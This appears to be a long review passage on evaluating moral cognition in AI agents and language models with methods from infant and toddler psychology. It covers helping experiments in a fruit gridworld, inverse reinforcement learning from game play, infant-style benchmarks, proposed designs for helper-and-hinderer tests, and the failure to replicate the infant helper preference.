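Haas (2020), in *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, addresses the problem of putting human norms and values into a form a machine can use, which she calls the translation problem. She proposes reinforcement learning as a common framework. Psychologists could use it to study how people weigh moral values, and engineers could use the results to build machines whose moral behaviour would pass for a person's. Her example is a gridworld, a simple simulated world made of squares, in which an agent learns to trade off profit against fair dealing. Economists have studied the same trade-off in people.

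In a gridworld, the designer has to specify exactly how much profit a given amount of fairness is worth in the agent's reward. The designer must either choose this value or estimate it from human behaviour, and the experiments that followed each did one or the other.

In 2022 Laura Weidinger, Madeline Reinecke and Haas made the link with children explicit in *Artificial moral cognition: Learning from developmental psychology*. Mao and colleagues follow its framework of separate behavioural targets, such as unrewarded helping, and Reinecke and Haas worked on both papers. Researchers often assess people's morality by describing what someone did and asking them what they think of it, but Mao and colleagues think this method translates poorly to AI.

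Dividing morality up in this way helps builders identify specific defects to work on, such as an agent helping only when it benefits from doing so. But an agent could pass every test on a list and still not be moral overall. For example, it might help a stranger carry fruit and then cheat the stranger when they divide it.

*Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) proposes using classic experiments with children as benchmarks for the moral abilities of language models. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make sequences of decisions, appeals to the way children absorb norms through empathy, reinforcement and culture. A builder could model an agent on that learning process without accepting any of the findings from puppet experiments with six-month-olds.

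### Toddlers who help and robots that finish the job

If an adult hanging up a towel drops a clothes peg, a 14-month-old will often pick it up and hand it back. *Predictive learning*, a paper on the role of prediction in early development, notes that infants do this without a request or a reward. They will also help strangers. The psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello studied whether toddlers still help when they have to give something up, such as leaving a fun toy to fetch an object for an adult. Mao and colleagues based their experiment on this work.

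Toddler helping has an advantage over the puppet shows as a model for machines, because researchers can see the child act and do not have to infer from a reach or a look that the child has evaluated anyone. In *A sociomoral quarrel*, Ruffman and Kong (2026) reject the claim that infants have innate moral insight, but they place the clearest early moral behaviour at around 18 to 24 months, when children can distinguish themselves from others and so feel empathy for someone who is sad. A builder who doubted every puppet study could therefore still take toddler helping as a design target.

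If Ruffman and Kong's dates are right, however, a 14-month-old who hands over a peg may be doing something simpler. One possibility comes from a robot described in *Predictive learning*. The robot first learned by itself to push a blue car and to cover a red marker. Its program then made it reduce prediction error, the mismatch between what it expected and what it observed. When it expected an action that did not happen, it could remove the mismatch by performing the action itself. This looked like help, although nothing in the program represented the other's welfare.

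A robot of this kind would probably complete any familiar action that someone else leaves unfinished, even an attempt to slam a box shut on another's fingers. A child who wanted to help would not complete a harmful action like that, so researchers could tell the two apart by letting each watch someone try and fail to hinder another.

Hamburg, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *A Marr-Inspired Framework for Raising “Good” Robots*, build a much larger plan around prediction. They follow the neuroscientist David Marr in describing a system at three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry it out. Their robots' problems are prosocial and are introduced in stages so that earlier abilities support later ones. The procedure is active inference, in which an agent learns and acts to keep its experience close to its predictions. The hardware imitates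 the brain and sits inside a body.

They suggest that such robots could in theory be energy-efficient, easy to understand and aligned with human prosocial values. Their evidence is a simulation in which an agent's learning carried over from one prosocial behaviour to another. This gives some support for teaching prosocial behaviours in stages, but it doesn't show that a robot would develop prosocial goals by itself, since the designers supply those goals.

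### Testing motives by raising the cost

Mao and colleagues introduce their method with the example of a man who volunteers at a charity only to impress a potential date. People tend to judge this more harshly than not volunteering at all. Asking him about his motives may not help, because he could lie or be mistaken. But the charity could assign the date to work elsewhere, or lengthen his shifts, and see whether he still turns up.

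Researchers measure motivation in animals in much the same way. In one design, an animal has to respond twice to get a reward, then 4 times, then 8, then 16, and the point at which it gives up shows how much it wants the reward. In another, experimenters put a barrier in front of the larger of two rewards and record how often the animal climbs over it. They also make the reward less valuable to distinguish purposeful actions, which then stop, from habits, which continue.

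An agent might keep helping at great cost only out of habit, because it cannot change its behaviour, and this is a problem for any test of moral motives. Mao and colleagues therefore set two conditions for concluding that one agent acts more morally than another. The more moral agent must show greater cost insensitivity when it helps, meaning that it keeps helping as the cost rises. It must also adjust sensibly to cost when it does something morally neutral.

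For example, suppose two agents each cross a wide desert to help a partner nine times out of ten. If the first crosses just as often to fetch fruit no better than the fruit beside it, its helping shows only that it is inflexible. If the second stops crossing for such fruit as the desert widens but still crosses to help, concern for the partner is a reasonable explanation.

The method relies only on behaviour, so researchers could in principle apply it to both a child and a program. This matters because a program might have nothing that corresponds to a human intention, which may make it impossible to compare intentions directly.

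The ranking sets no limit on cost insensitivity, however. An agent that would cross any desert to deliver a single piece of fruit would rank highest, though it might do more good by helping someone closer. Mao and colleagues note that even a sincere volunteer will cut back if the shifts grow long enough. The ranking therefore makes sense only when the cost is low enough that helping is clearly worthwhile.

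### A tall agent, a short agent and a desert

The fruit world that Mao and colleagues built gives each agent abilities and knowledge that the other lacks.

| | Tall agent | Short agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where it can pick fruit | Trees and shrubs | Shrubs only, succeeding 30% of the time |
| Fruit that earns it reward | Red and yellow | Yellow only |
| Can tell red fruit from yellow | No | Yes |
| Can tell trees from shrubs | Yes | No |

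The tall agent can manage alone, but the short agent needs help to get yellow fruit down from a tree. The tall agent cannot see which fruits are yellow, so the short agent has to show which ones are by trying to pick them. The researchers counted a helping event when the short agent tried and failed to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent then picked that fruit and dropped it, and the short agent then picked it up and ate it.

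When the environment includes a fruit-free desert, yellow fruit grows only above it and red fruit only below it. The tall agent cannot eat while crossing, so the wider the desert, the more eating time the agent loses if it leaves its own best route to help. This lost time is the equivalent of the toy the toddler abandoned.

The desert's size was 0 or an odd number from 1 to 15 in training, and an even number from 0 to 20 in testing. The agents were therefore tested on some sizes between those used in training and on three (16, 18 and 20) that were larger. Each agent's network included a memory that let it take in its new surroundings and adapt to them during the test, although its learned settings no longer changed. This technique is called memory-based meta-reinforcement learning.

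### A penalty for getting ahead

Mao and colleagues gave the tall agent concern for its partner by adding a penalty to its reward:

r′ = r − b × max(R_tall − R_short, 0)

Here r is the reward from any fruit the tall agent has just eaten, and r′ is the reward it is trained on. R_tall and R_short are running totals of each agent's recent rewards. At every step, the program multiplies the old total by 0.975 and adds any new reward, so a fruit counts for about half as much after 27 steps. The number b sets how strongly the formula penalises the tall agent for being ahead. If the tall agent is level or behind, the penalty is zero.

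This is one half of a standard economic model of inequity aversion, the dislike of unequal outcomes. Mao and colleagues left out the other half, a dislike of having less than someone else. The short agent received no such penalty and was trained only to get fruit for itself.

Suppose a fruit is worth 1 to whichever agent eats it. The tall agent has just eaten one, which brings its running total to 4, while the short agent's total is 1. With b at 0.75, the tall agent's reward for the step is 1 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.25, because the penalty for being 3 ahead outweighs the reward from the fruit. With b at 0.25, its reward is 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.25.

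The table compares this with what would have happened in the same step if nobody had eaten the fruit (a gap of 2) or if the short agent had eaten it (a gap of 1).

| Agent | Tall agent eats | Nobody eats | Short agent eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (b = 0.75) | −1.25 | −1.50 | −0.75 |
| B (b = 0.5) | −0.50 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| C (b = 0.25) | 0.25 | −0.50 | −0.25 |

The tall agent loses 1 by giving the fruit away but narrows the gap by 2, so within a single step giving is better only if b is above 0.5. Agent A does better by giving, agent C does better by eating, and agent B does equally well either way. The calculation leaves out travel, which makes giving less attractive, and later steps, which make it more attractive because the running totals carry the gap forward. Over a longer period, even agent C could benefit from sharing if it would otherwise stay well ahead.

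Because the penalty depends on running totals, the tall agent can also avoid it by eating less, without helping anyone. Compared with leaving the fruit, agent A gains 0.25 in the step when it eats, but loses about 0.73 in the next step if it is still ahead. There is no penalty when both agents go hungry. In Ullman and colleagues' model, by contrast, the helper's reward rises whenever the other agent's expected reward does. Mao and colleagues' penalty is closer to discomfort at having more than someone else.

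### How helping fell with distance

As the desert grew wider, the tall agents helped less. Agent A consistently helped more than agent B, and agent C stopped helping altogether. This order matched the strength of the penalty each agent had trained with.

The test correctly ranked the three agents by how much concern for inequality the researchers had given them, which is encouraging. But three agents can be ranked in only six ways, so chance alone would produce the correct order about 17% of the time. Mao and colleagues also trained only one tall agent at each value of b, and two reinforcement-learning runs with identical settings can turn out quite differently. Training several agents at each value would show how much of the difference between agents came from the penalty.

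The short agents may also have contributed. Each tall agent trained with a short partner, and a helping event begins when the short agent tries and fails to pick a fruit. Agent C's partner might have learned that trying for fruit beyond its reach never brought help, and so tried less often, which would have given Agent C fewer chances to help. Researchers could check this by measuring what share of failed attempts led to help.

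The width of the desert is also an imperfect measure of how much the tall agent gives up to help its partner. The tall agent can eat either colour, so if it settled among the yellow fruit, it could help without crossing the desert. It would give up more as the desert widened only if its own search for food took it to the red side. Knowing where each agent spent its time would make the result easier to interpret.

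### Concern or inflexibility

Mao and colleagues tested only the helping behaviour, not whether the agents adjusted to cost in a morally neutral task, so they say they cannot yet conclude anything about the agents' moral cognition. Agent A may have kept helping because it was generally inflexible. They suspect that if they removed the short agent from the world, the tall agents would not understand the difference and would carry on as before.

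A neutral version of the task could offer the tall agent slightly better fruit on the far side of the desert, with no partner present. A flexible agent would cross for the better fruit only when the desert was narrow. If agent A crossed every time, its persistence in helping would be weak evidence of concern for others.

Passing that test would not show where an agent's concern for others came from. The researchers wrote the concern into the reward, giving agent A three times as much as agent C, and then found that agent A helped more. The experiment therefore checks a way of measuring concern, but gives no reason to expect concern to appear in an agent whose designers had not put it there.

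It is also debatable whether the agents' help was unrewarded, as the 2022 framework requires. The toddler who puts down a toy gets nothing from the experimenter. The tall agent got nothing from the fruit it gave away, but during training its penalty shrank when its partner ate. One could say that it helped in order to reduce its penalty, as the volunteer helped to impress his date.

However, a person who helps because inequality makes them uncomfortable is also relieving their own discomfort, and few people would call them selfish in the way the volunteer is. The volunteer's motive has nothing to do with the people he helps, so he stops when the date leaves. The tall agent's penalty, by contrast, depends on its partner. If that dependence is enough for a good motive, agents A, B and C all had one, in different strengths. If a good motive also requires understanding or feeling, measuring how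 much an agent gives up to help will not detect it.

The test also has a more modest practical use for builders, which does not depend on settling this question. An agent that helps when it has to give up little may stop when it has to give up more. By gradually increasing what the agent must give up, builders can find the point where it stops helping before people come to rely on it.

### Learning altruism from adults at play

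In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) let human behaviour determine how much an agent should care about others. They compare their agent to a child who picks up the values of its culture by watching people. Their method, inverse reinforcement learning, estimates a reward function from someone's behaviour. It resembles inverse planning, except that the agent then adopts the estimated rewards as its own.

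The behaviour came from 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino. They played a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which cooks make onion soup against the clock. In the first round, each participant worked in a kitchen with onions close to the stove. A computer-controlled cook in the next kitchen had to walk much further for onions and repeatedly asked for help. The participant could leave an onion on a counter between the kitchens, but this took time away from making soup.

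Latino participants gave away an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants 0.14. In the second round, everyone worked in the worse kitchen, and a randomly chosen half had a neighbour who shared. Participants who had received help shared more in the third round than in the first, while the others did not.

The researchers trained their agents on the first round. They extracted 2,958 sequences, each running from when a participant picked up an onion to when they put it in their own pot or gave it away. Participants gave the onion away in 476 sequences (about 16%). The program started with a guess at the reward function, trained an agent on that guess, and compared the situations the agent got into with those in the human data. It then adjusted the guess to reduce the difference and repeated the process.

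The agent trained on Latino participants put a higher value on sharing than the one trained on White participants, and this remained true in six new kitchen layouts without more training. Both agents then played a game about money in which, at every step, an agent with a good income could keep its savings or give one unit to a poorer agent. Each agent valued having money itself at 1. The agent trained on Latino participants valued the other agent's having money at 0.27, compared with 0.08 for the one trained on White participants, and it donated more often.

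A rough calculation shows how these values lead to donations. Suppose that donating one unit would keep the poorer agent from running out for one more step. If the donor later runs out for a step as a result, it loses the 1 it would have had and incurs a penalty of 1. Donating is then worthwhile if the chance of the donor running out this way is below about 13% for the agent trained on Latino participants, or 4% for the other. This fits the researchers' observation that the agents donated more when they had plenty and the recipient had little.

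The results in the money game therefore follow fairly directly from the two values. The researchers specified by hand that having an onion corresponded to having money, so the agents did not have to discover the similarity. Nobody has yet checked whether Latino and White people differ in the money game as the agents did. Oliveira and colleagues say that if people don't differ in this way, the agents are misaligned with the cultures they learned from.

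Calling the difference "cultural" may also be an overstatement. The gap between the two groups' averages was less than half the standard deviation within either group, so an agent trained on a group's average would describe many of its members badly. Women made up 78% of the White participants but 52% of the Latino ones, and the researchers say gender also influenced how people played. Sharing also cost participants no money, because their pay did not depend on how many soups they delivered.

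The strength of these agents' concern for others comes from what people did, so it is better justified than in Mao and colleagues' agents. But an agent that learns from a community can learn its prejudices as well as its generosity. Oliveira and colleagues point out that children acquire racial biases by watching adults, and suggest filters to stop an agent from learning or acting on discriminatory behaviour. Someone would have to specify what the filters should block, which brings back the explicit rules that learning by observation was supposed to replace.

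## Giving infants' tasks to AI models

Mao and colleagues designed a task around the agents they had built, but other researchers have given machines the tests that psychologists give to babies. Some of these tests leave out helping and measure only whether a machine can infer a goal from movement. A machine that cannot tell what the climber wants has no basis for telling a helper from a hinderer.

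### Goals in a world of moving shapes

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turned infant looking-time experiments into a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring method. The videos show a grid from above, where simple shapes without eyes or limbs move around obstacles and towards objects. Each episode begins with eight videos in which a shape behaves consistently, followed by two possible endings. One ending fits the shape's apparent goal but looks unlike the earlier videos, while the other looks like them but does not fit the goal. An observer who only compares appearances will therefore be surprised by the ending that fits the goal.

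The central task copies a 1998 experiment by the psychologist Amanda Woodward. Infants of five and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left and ignore a bear on the right. The toys then changed places. The infants looked longer when the hand reached left again, now for the bear, than when it reached right for the ball. They had apparently understood the hand's goal as the ball, not the left side. In the benchmark, a shape replaces the hand.

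Gandhi and colleagues measured a neural network's surprise by its prediction error, since it has no looking time to measure. As the video plays, the network predicts what will happen next, and a program measures how far each prediction is from what happens. The largest error in an ending counts as the network's surprise. In an example from a preprint of the later infant study, a network that predicts a move up and to the left gets the maximum surprise score if the shape moves down and to the right. The network is scored correct on an episode if its surprise is greater for the ending that doesn't fit the goal, so guessing gives 50%. The researchers used the largest error because averaging the errors over a whole ending gave the networks lower accuracy.

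The benchmark includes 28,000 practice episodes, all with sensible endings, and the networks trained on 80% of them. In some episodes, a shape repeatedly chose the same one of two objects right beside it. In others, it travelled to a single distant object. A network that combined these lessons would pass the central task, but none of the three did. Two scored about 48% and mostly predicted that the shape would go to the closer object. The third scored 26%, well below chance, because it had learned to treat the location, rather than the object, as the goal.

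Average scores can be misleading, as another task shows. A shape fetches a key to remove a barrier around an object, and the observer should expect it to fetch the key only when the barrier is in the way. The networks averaged 67% to 80%, but they scored about 99% when there was no barrier and only 47% to 63% when they had to distinguish a needed key from an unneeded one. They had apparently learned that shapes go straight to objects, which is enough whenever no key is needed. A test of helping would have the same weakness if a simple rule could succeed in most of its scenes.

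### Eleven-month-olds take the same test

In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) gave the benchmark to 11-month-olds over Zoom and asked the parents to keep their eyes closed. They began with two tasks and 26 infants. They then ran all six tasks with 58 infants in 288 sessions, following a preregistered plan. For comparison, they tested three neural networks like those of 2021.

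| Task | Ending that should surprise an observer who reads goals | Infants | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | After the objects swap places, the shape goes to the other object | Looked longer (p = 0.049) | None succeeded |
| Multi-agent | The original shape, not a newcomer, goes to the other object | No reliable difference (p = 0.071, in the opposite direction) | No difference |
| Inaccessible goal | The shape goes to the other object though its usual one is within reach | No difference (p = 0.891) | One seemed to succeed, probably by a shortcut |
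| Efficient agent | The shape takes an unnecessary detour | Looked longer (p = 0.008) | All succeeded |
| Inefficient agent | A shape that has always taken needless detours takes another | No reliable difference (p = 0.119) | Did not expect efficiency |
| Instrumental action | The shape fetches a key it doesn't need | No difference (p = 0.853) | Seemed to succeed, by a shortcut |

The infants clearly succeeded on only two of the six tasks. Stojnić and colleagues suggest reasons for the other results. For example, the newcomer appeared in only one ending and may have drawn attention to that ending, and the infants had never handled anything like the key. Both reasons are plausible, but neither has been tested in this benchmark.

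The right answer to the inefficient-agent task is also uncertain. In 2021 Gandhi and colleagues counted a network as correct if it had no expectation about a shape that had always moved inefficiently, because earlier studies suggested that infants have none. In 2023 they interpreted infants as expecting even this shape to become efficient, because the infants' surprise did not differ reliably between the efficient and inefficient shapes. But failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. A builder who treats this task as a measure of what babies know would be relying on an answer that infant studies have not clearly established.

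Stojnić and colleagues also summarised the comparison in one number per network, the typical gap between its surprise and the infants' on a common scale. The three gaps were 0.297, 0.319 and 0.492. A hypothetical network that showed no surprise at any ending would have a gap of 0.143, smaller than any real network's. This is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems, because the infants' own reactions were small. A network that agreed with them on every task but reacted three times as strongly would have a gap of 0.286, almost as large as the best real network's.

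The goal-directed task is better evidence of a difference between infants and networks. The infants' success was only just statistically significant, but it appeared in both experiments (p = 0.040 in the smaller one). None of the networks succeeded, despite thousands of practice episodes. Inverse planning represents goals explicitly and might do better, but it needs labels showing which shapes are agents and which are objects, and videos don't include them.

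### A language model that always chose the helper

For *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023), Eliza Kosoy and colleagues rewrote 12 developmental experiments as text and gave them to LaMDA, a now-obsolete Google language model. In the helper and hinderer task, character A helps character B towards a goal, and character C gets in B's way. The researchers asked LaMDA whether it would rather engage with A or C.

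They ran each task ten times, and human coders scored every run from 0 to 5. A score of 5 meant that every answer was correct and as good as a child's, and a 3 meant that between half and three-quarters were correct. LaMDA got 0 if its reply was irrelevant or if it failed a control question, such as where a hidden toy really was. The final score is an average over runs and coders, so random answers to a question with two options would score near the middle of the scale.

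LaMDA scored 5.0 on the helper task, the only perfect score in the study. It averaged 4.33 for social and moral understanding as a whole, 2.91 for perception, 2.86 for reasoning about other people's beliefs and 1.34 for causal reasoning. Most of the causal tasks involved a machine that plays music when certain objects, which psychologists call "blickets", are placed on it. Children can work out which objects are blickets from a few trials, but LaMDA could not, and it once identified a bright blue wig as one.

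Kosoy and colleagues suggest that the core of social and moral understanding may be discoverable through language, while causal learning needs exploration of the physical world. The scores fit this idea, but they also fit a model that has only learned which answer is usual. In stories, advice columns and school rules, people who help are praised and people who get in the way are criticised. A model that predicts text will have learned from this that "the helpful one" is the usual answer when asked whom one would rather be with, and it can give that answer without having formed an opinion of either character.

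A related problem is contamination, since the training text may include the test itself. In pilot runs, LaMDA cited published papers on the experiments it was taking. The researchers therefore changed names, objects and colours, and replaced "blicket" with the invented word "Zerpda". These changes make it harder to recall a particular paper, but a story in which one character assists and another obstructs is still recognisable.

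Turning a puppet show into text also removes much of the inference the task requires. A baby who sees a red circle slide back down a slope has to infer that it wanted to get up. If a written version says that one character helped another towards a goal, the reader doesn't have to infer this and only has to choose between a character described as helping and one described as obstructing.

LaMDA's other scores suggest that it chose the helper by a different route from the one proposed for infants. It scored 1.98 on a written version of Woodward's experiment, often failing to say which object a person would reach for after the objects had swapped places. Kosoy and colleagues note that five-month-olds can solve this task. If infants evaluate helpers by inferring goals, they need the ability that LaMDA lacked. In another task, a character dropped something by accident or on purpose. LaMDA often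 offered to help, as toddlers do, but whereas toddlers distinguished between the two cases, LaMDA sometimes offered help when the character had meant to drop the object.

The helper task had only one condition, with no failed attempts to help and no lifeless object in place of the character in need. It is also unclear which infant experiment the task corresponds to, because the paper cites a 2013 study of infants' liking for those who harm dissimilar others and gives an age of 18 months. The model's ten identical answers to one prompt show that it was consistent, but they are not comparable to ten infants choosing independently.

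These results count against using the order of infant development as milestones for language models. LaMDA failed some tasks that babies pass and did better on some that children master years later. The results also show that a language model can very easily state a preference for helpers. LaMDA had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its behaviour. This training has since become common, so a newer model may also favour helpers because raters liked such answers.

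### Newer models and Woodward's task

Vision-language models accept images or video as well as text, so researchers can show them a scene without describing it. In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025, since revised), Treger and Ullman gave eight of these models a video version of Woodward's experiment. In half the videos, a person or an animal moves to one of two objects. The objects then swap places, and the viewer picks the likelier continuation from two pictures. The correct answer is that the actor will go to the same object in its new place. In the other half, a pendulum knocks a ball or another lifeless thing towards one of the objects, and the correct answer is that it will go to the same place as before. The researchers also tested 200 adults, who each watched one video.

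| | Person or animal: correct (%) | Lifeless thing: correct (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75 | 81 | 78 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 88 | 86.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 90 | 76.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 58 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 94 | 65.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 50 | 51.5 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48 | 49 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 60 | 47.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41 | 47 | 44 |

Models need to be tested on both kinds of video, because one that always answered "the same place" would get every lifeless video right and every animate one wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 leaned towards that answer, choosing the same place in 63% of the animate videos. GPT-5.2 had the opposite bias. Qwen 3.5 Plus did at least as well as the adults on both kinds, so it is no longer true that AI models in general fail this task. The four weakest models were close to guessing.

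A model that succeeds at this task may still lack abilities that the hill scene requires. The actor in these videos reaches its object before the swap, whereas the climber has only failed when the helper arrives, so the viewer must infer its goal from failed attempts. The videos also don't require the viewer to consider what one character wants for another. Woodward's experiment is famous, so a model might have learned from its training data that people go for the object, even though the drawings were new. The "correct" answer is also partly a convention, since a quarter of the adults disagreed with it.

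Treger and Ullman also asked whether a network learns better if it acquires simple concepts first, as infants seem to. They trained pairs of identically built networks to predict where an actor would go. One network in each pair received a label for whether the actor was animate, and the other had to learn the difference without one. With 320 training examples, the labelled network reached 100% accuracy and the unlabelled one about 80%. In a longer version of the task with new actors, the figures were 100% and 65%.

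The label makes the comparison unfair, because in this task it determines which rule applies. In a later, fairer experiment, both networks saw extra frames showing whether the actor moved by itself. One network learned to sort actors into animate and inanimate before learning to predict, while the other learned to predict directly. The staged network was almost perfect, while the direct one scored about 60% with the smallest training set and 85% with the largest. This supports treating infant abilities as milestones, provided that someone already knows which milestones matter, since the researchers chose the categories for the staged network. They did not extend the training to helping.

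### Seeing a social scene and acting on it

Recent tests of broader social skills suggest that vision is still a weak point. *Can Agents Read the Room?* (2026) placed multimodal models in simulated social situations. The models scored an average of 77.42 on goals they could reach mainly through dialogue, and 56.53 on goals that depended on seeing a facial expression, a posture or a gaze. Only 85 goals, about 15% of the total, were visual, so a benchmark that didn't score the two kinds separately would mostly measure skill with words.

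Training may be part of the cause. *SocialFusion* (2025) compared visual encoders, the components that turn an image into numbers, before and after they became part of a vision-language model, and found that they were worse at understanding social interaction afterwards. If this holds for the newest systems, a model could get better at conversation while getting worse at perceiving who is doing what to whom.

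Understanding what others believe does not guarantee suitable action. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tested 16 vision-language models in 200 trials each, using cooperative and competitive scenes where they had to signal without words. Most failed to produce a signal that pointed consistently in one direction, and the models receiving signals failed to act on them even when they were usable. A purpose-built system with an explicit model of other minds did both, so the task was possible. Changing the images had almost no effect on one of the smaller models, MiniCPM-8b, and another, InternVL-8b, gave better signals without images.

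None of these studies uses the helper and hinderer show. A short search on 4 December 2026 found no study that tested a current model on video of the hill scene. LaMDA's perfect score is therefore still the clearest result on the helper task, but LaMDA is obsolete and read only a description of the scene.

### Right answers and moral competence

As with the helper task, a language model can pass a test of moral judgment for the wrong reasons. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model that chooses the helper because the helper always comes first in the story lacks moral competence, even though its answer is right.

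The distinction matters in practice because a model that responds to the right considerations is more likely to behave well in cases nobody has tested. UAB, one co-author's university, gives allocating organ transplants as an example of a decision where this would matter. Haas and colleagues recommend combining adversarial and confirmatory evaluations. In the hill scene, an adversarial test would change something irrelevant, such as the helper's colour, and try to make the model switch. A confirmatory test would change something relevant, such as the climber's goal, and check that the model does switch.

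Existing tests often make the morally relevant considerations too easy to find. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise the reliance on ready-made scenarios with the moral features already highlighted. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, find that evaluations put too much weight on whether the verdict is right and too little on the reasoning. Adding pictures does not necessarily help. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) showed models an image with a written description of it and asked whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, so a model could have answered from the description alone.

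Asking a model for its reasons helps only partly, because it can give a plausible reason after choosing on some other basis. Researchers can instead vary the scene and see whether the choice changes, as they do with infants.

### Designing a sound test

A sound test would first check that the model recognises the climber's goal. The tester would stop the video before anyone intervenes and ask where the climber is trying to go. If the model cannot answer correctly, its later choice is not evidence of how it evaluates helpers.

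The scenes have to be new because hills, boxes and balls are common in the psychological literature. A program could generate different situations, such as a shape trying to squeeze through a gap that another shape widens or narrows. The tester would keep the scenes private and show them without captions or words like "help". The tester can also repeat the questions with a blank screen. If the answers stay the same, the model is relying on the wording of the questions rather than the video.

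Each scene also needs a second version in which the two characters swap roles. A model that always picks the blue square will choose the helper in half of all scenes, but never in both versions of the same scene. Random guessing picks the helper in both versions 25% of the time. The tester should vary the order of events and the side of the screen each character appears on in the same way.

The helper and the hinderer need to match in other features. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023) notes that in many infant studies the character in need showed pleasure only when someone helped it. The helper also tended to imitate this character or move in time with it more than the hinderer did. A model could favour the more sociable character without considering anyone's goal. The climber should therefore react identically in both scenes,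 and both characters should copy its movements equally often.

Once those features are equal, a few variations can expose the remaining shortcuts. In the table, A always appears first and pushes up or tries to, while B pushes down or tries to.

| Scene | Evaluating by goals and intentions | Favouring upward pushes | Favouring good outcomes | Favouring whoever appears first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
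| Climber wants to go up, and both pushes work | A | A | A | A |
| Climber wants to go down, and both pushes work | B | A | B | A |
| A lifeless block replaces the climber | No preference | A | No preference | A |
| Climber wants to go up, but A's push fails and B's fails too, so the climber goes down after A and up after B | A | A | B | A |

The ordinary scene, which is close to the one LaMDA read about, does not distinguish between these strategies. The lifeless block serves the same purpose as the mechanical claw in the infant experiments, and the failed attempts separate intentions from outcomes, as in Hamlin's study. Only the strategy in the second column gives the right answer in all four rows. A tester should report each row separately, because an average could hide a failure, as it did in the key task.

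Sample size works differently for AI models than for infants, because the tester needs many different scenes rather than repeated runs of one. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* set its models to give the same answer each time they saw a given scene, so running it again would have added nothing. Even when a model's answers vary, ten runs of one scene mostly measure its reaction to that scene. With 200 scenes of each type, the margin of error on a percentage is about seven points either way, much smaller than in a study of 16 babies.

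Finally, the test should measure what the model does. After the video, the model could control a shape in the same world and choose one of the two characters as a partner for a job that needs two. Nobody should tell it to pick a good partner. The tester could place the helper further away, so that choosing it takes longer, as Mao and colleagues did with the desert. If the model praises the helper but teams up with whichever character is nearer, its stated preference does not guide its behaviour.

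However, a model may choose a useful partner out of prudence. To distinguish this from evaluation, the tester could let the model give a token to one of the characters just before the model leaves the world for good. A model that still gives it to the helper has nothing to gain. This would not show that the model likes the helper as a person might, since it could be following a pattern learned from text about rewarding kindness. But it would show that the pattern extends from words to unfamiliar moving shapes and influences behaviour, which no written test can establish.

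Adults and children could take the same test as the model, much as *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compares vision-language models with children on cognitive tasks. Their answers would show whether the scenes are clear and provide a baseline for the model's scores. Infants' results can't yet be used to set a passing mark, because infants in the 37-laboratory replication chose the helper about half the time.

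## The replication failure and the evidence that remains

Within a few years of 2007, other laboratories began to have trouble repeating the helper result. Scarf and colleagues' experiments with the bouncing climber were an early sign. In 2015 Salvadori and colleagues twice repeated the box scene from Hamlin and Wynn's 2011 study and did not find the preference for the helper either time. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, used the hill scene again with infants about five months older than the oldest group in the original study, and did not find the preference either. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*, count these among seven published studies that failed to reproduce the 2007 findings.

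They also list three unpublished failed replications from 2016. One was Hamlin's own attempt to repeat the box show. In another, Woo and Hamlin used a cartoon version of the hill, and older babies preferred the helper but younger ones did not. Several other teams did find the preference, so the record before 2025 was mixed.

### What a study of 16 infants can show

Small studies would produce mixed results even if infants really did prefer helpers. Suppose that two thirds of infants prefer helpers and that each study tests 16 infants. On a two-tailed test, 12 helper choices give p = 0.08 and 13 give p = 0.02, so a study needs at least 13 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Only about 17% of studies would reach that number, so roughly five careful studies out of six would report no significant preference.

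Studies that reach the threshold of 13 out of 16 will overstate the true rate of 67%, because 13 out of 16 is already 81%. The average among these studies is 84%.

The table gives the same calculation for two other true shares, one of them pure chance. Its last column adds publication bias, on the assumption that a study with a significant preference for the helper is 4.7 times as likely to be published as any other study. Li and colleagues take this ratio from a database of meta-analyses in developmental psychology.

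| True share of infants who prefer the helper | Chance that a study of 16 is significant | Average share in the significant studies | Average share in all published studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 83% | 51% |
| 67% | 17% | 84% | 73% |
| 80% | 60% | 87% | 85% |

In a study of 16 infants, a statistically significant result looks much the same whether the true preference is strong, moderate or absent. Readers can therefore learn little about the strength of the preference from seeing that 13 or 14 infants chose the helper.

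### Two meta-analyses

In 2018, Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian published a meta-analysis that combined 26 studies to give a more precise estimate than any one of them could. The infants in these studies chose between characters by hand, and about two thirds preferred the helpful or fair one. The preference did not detectably differ with the infants' age or between cartoons and real events. But it was stronger in published studies than in unpublished ones, which is a sign of publication bias.

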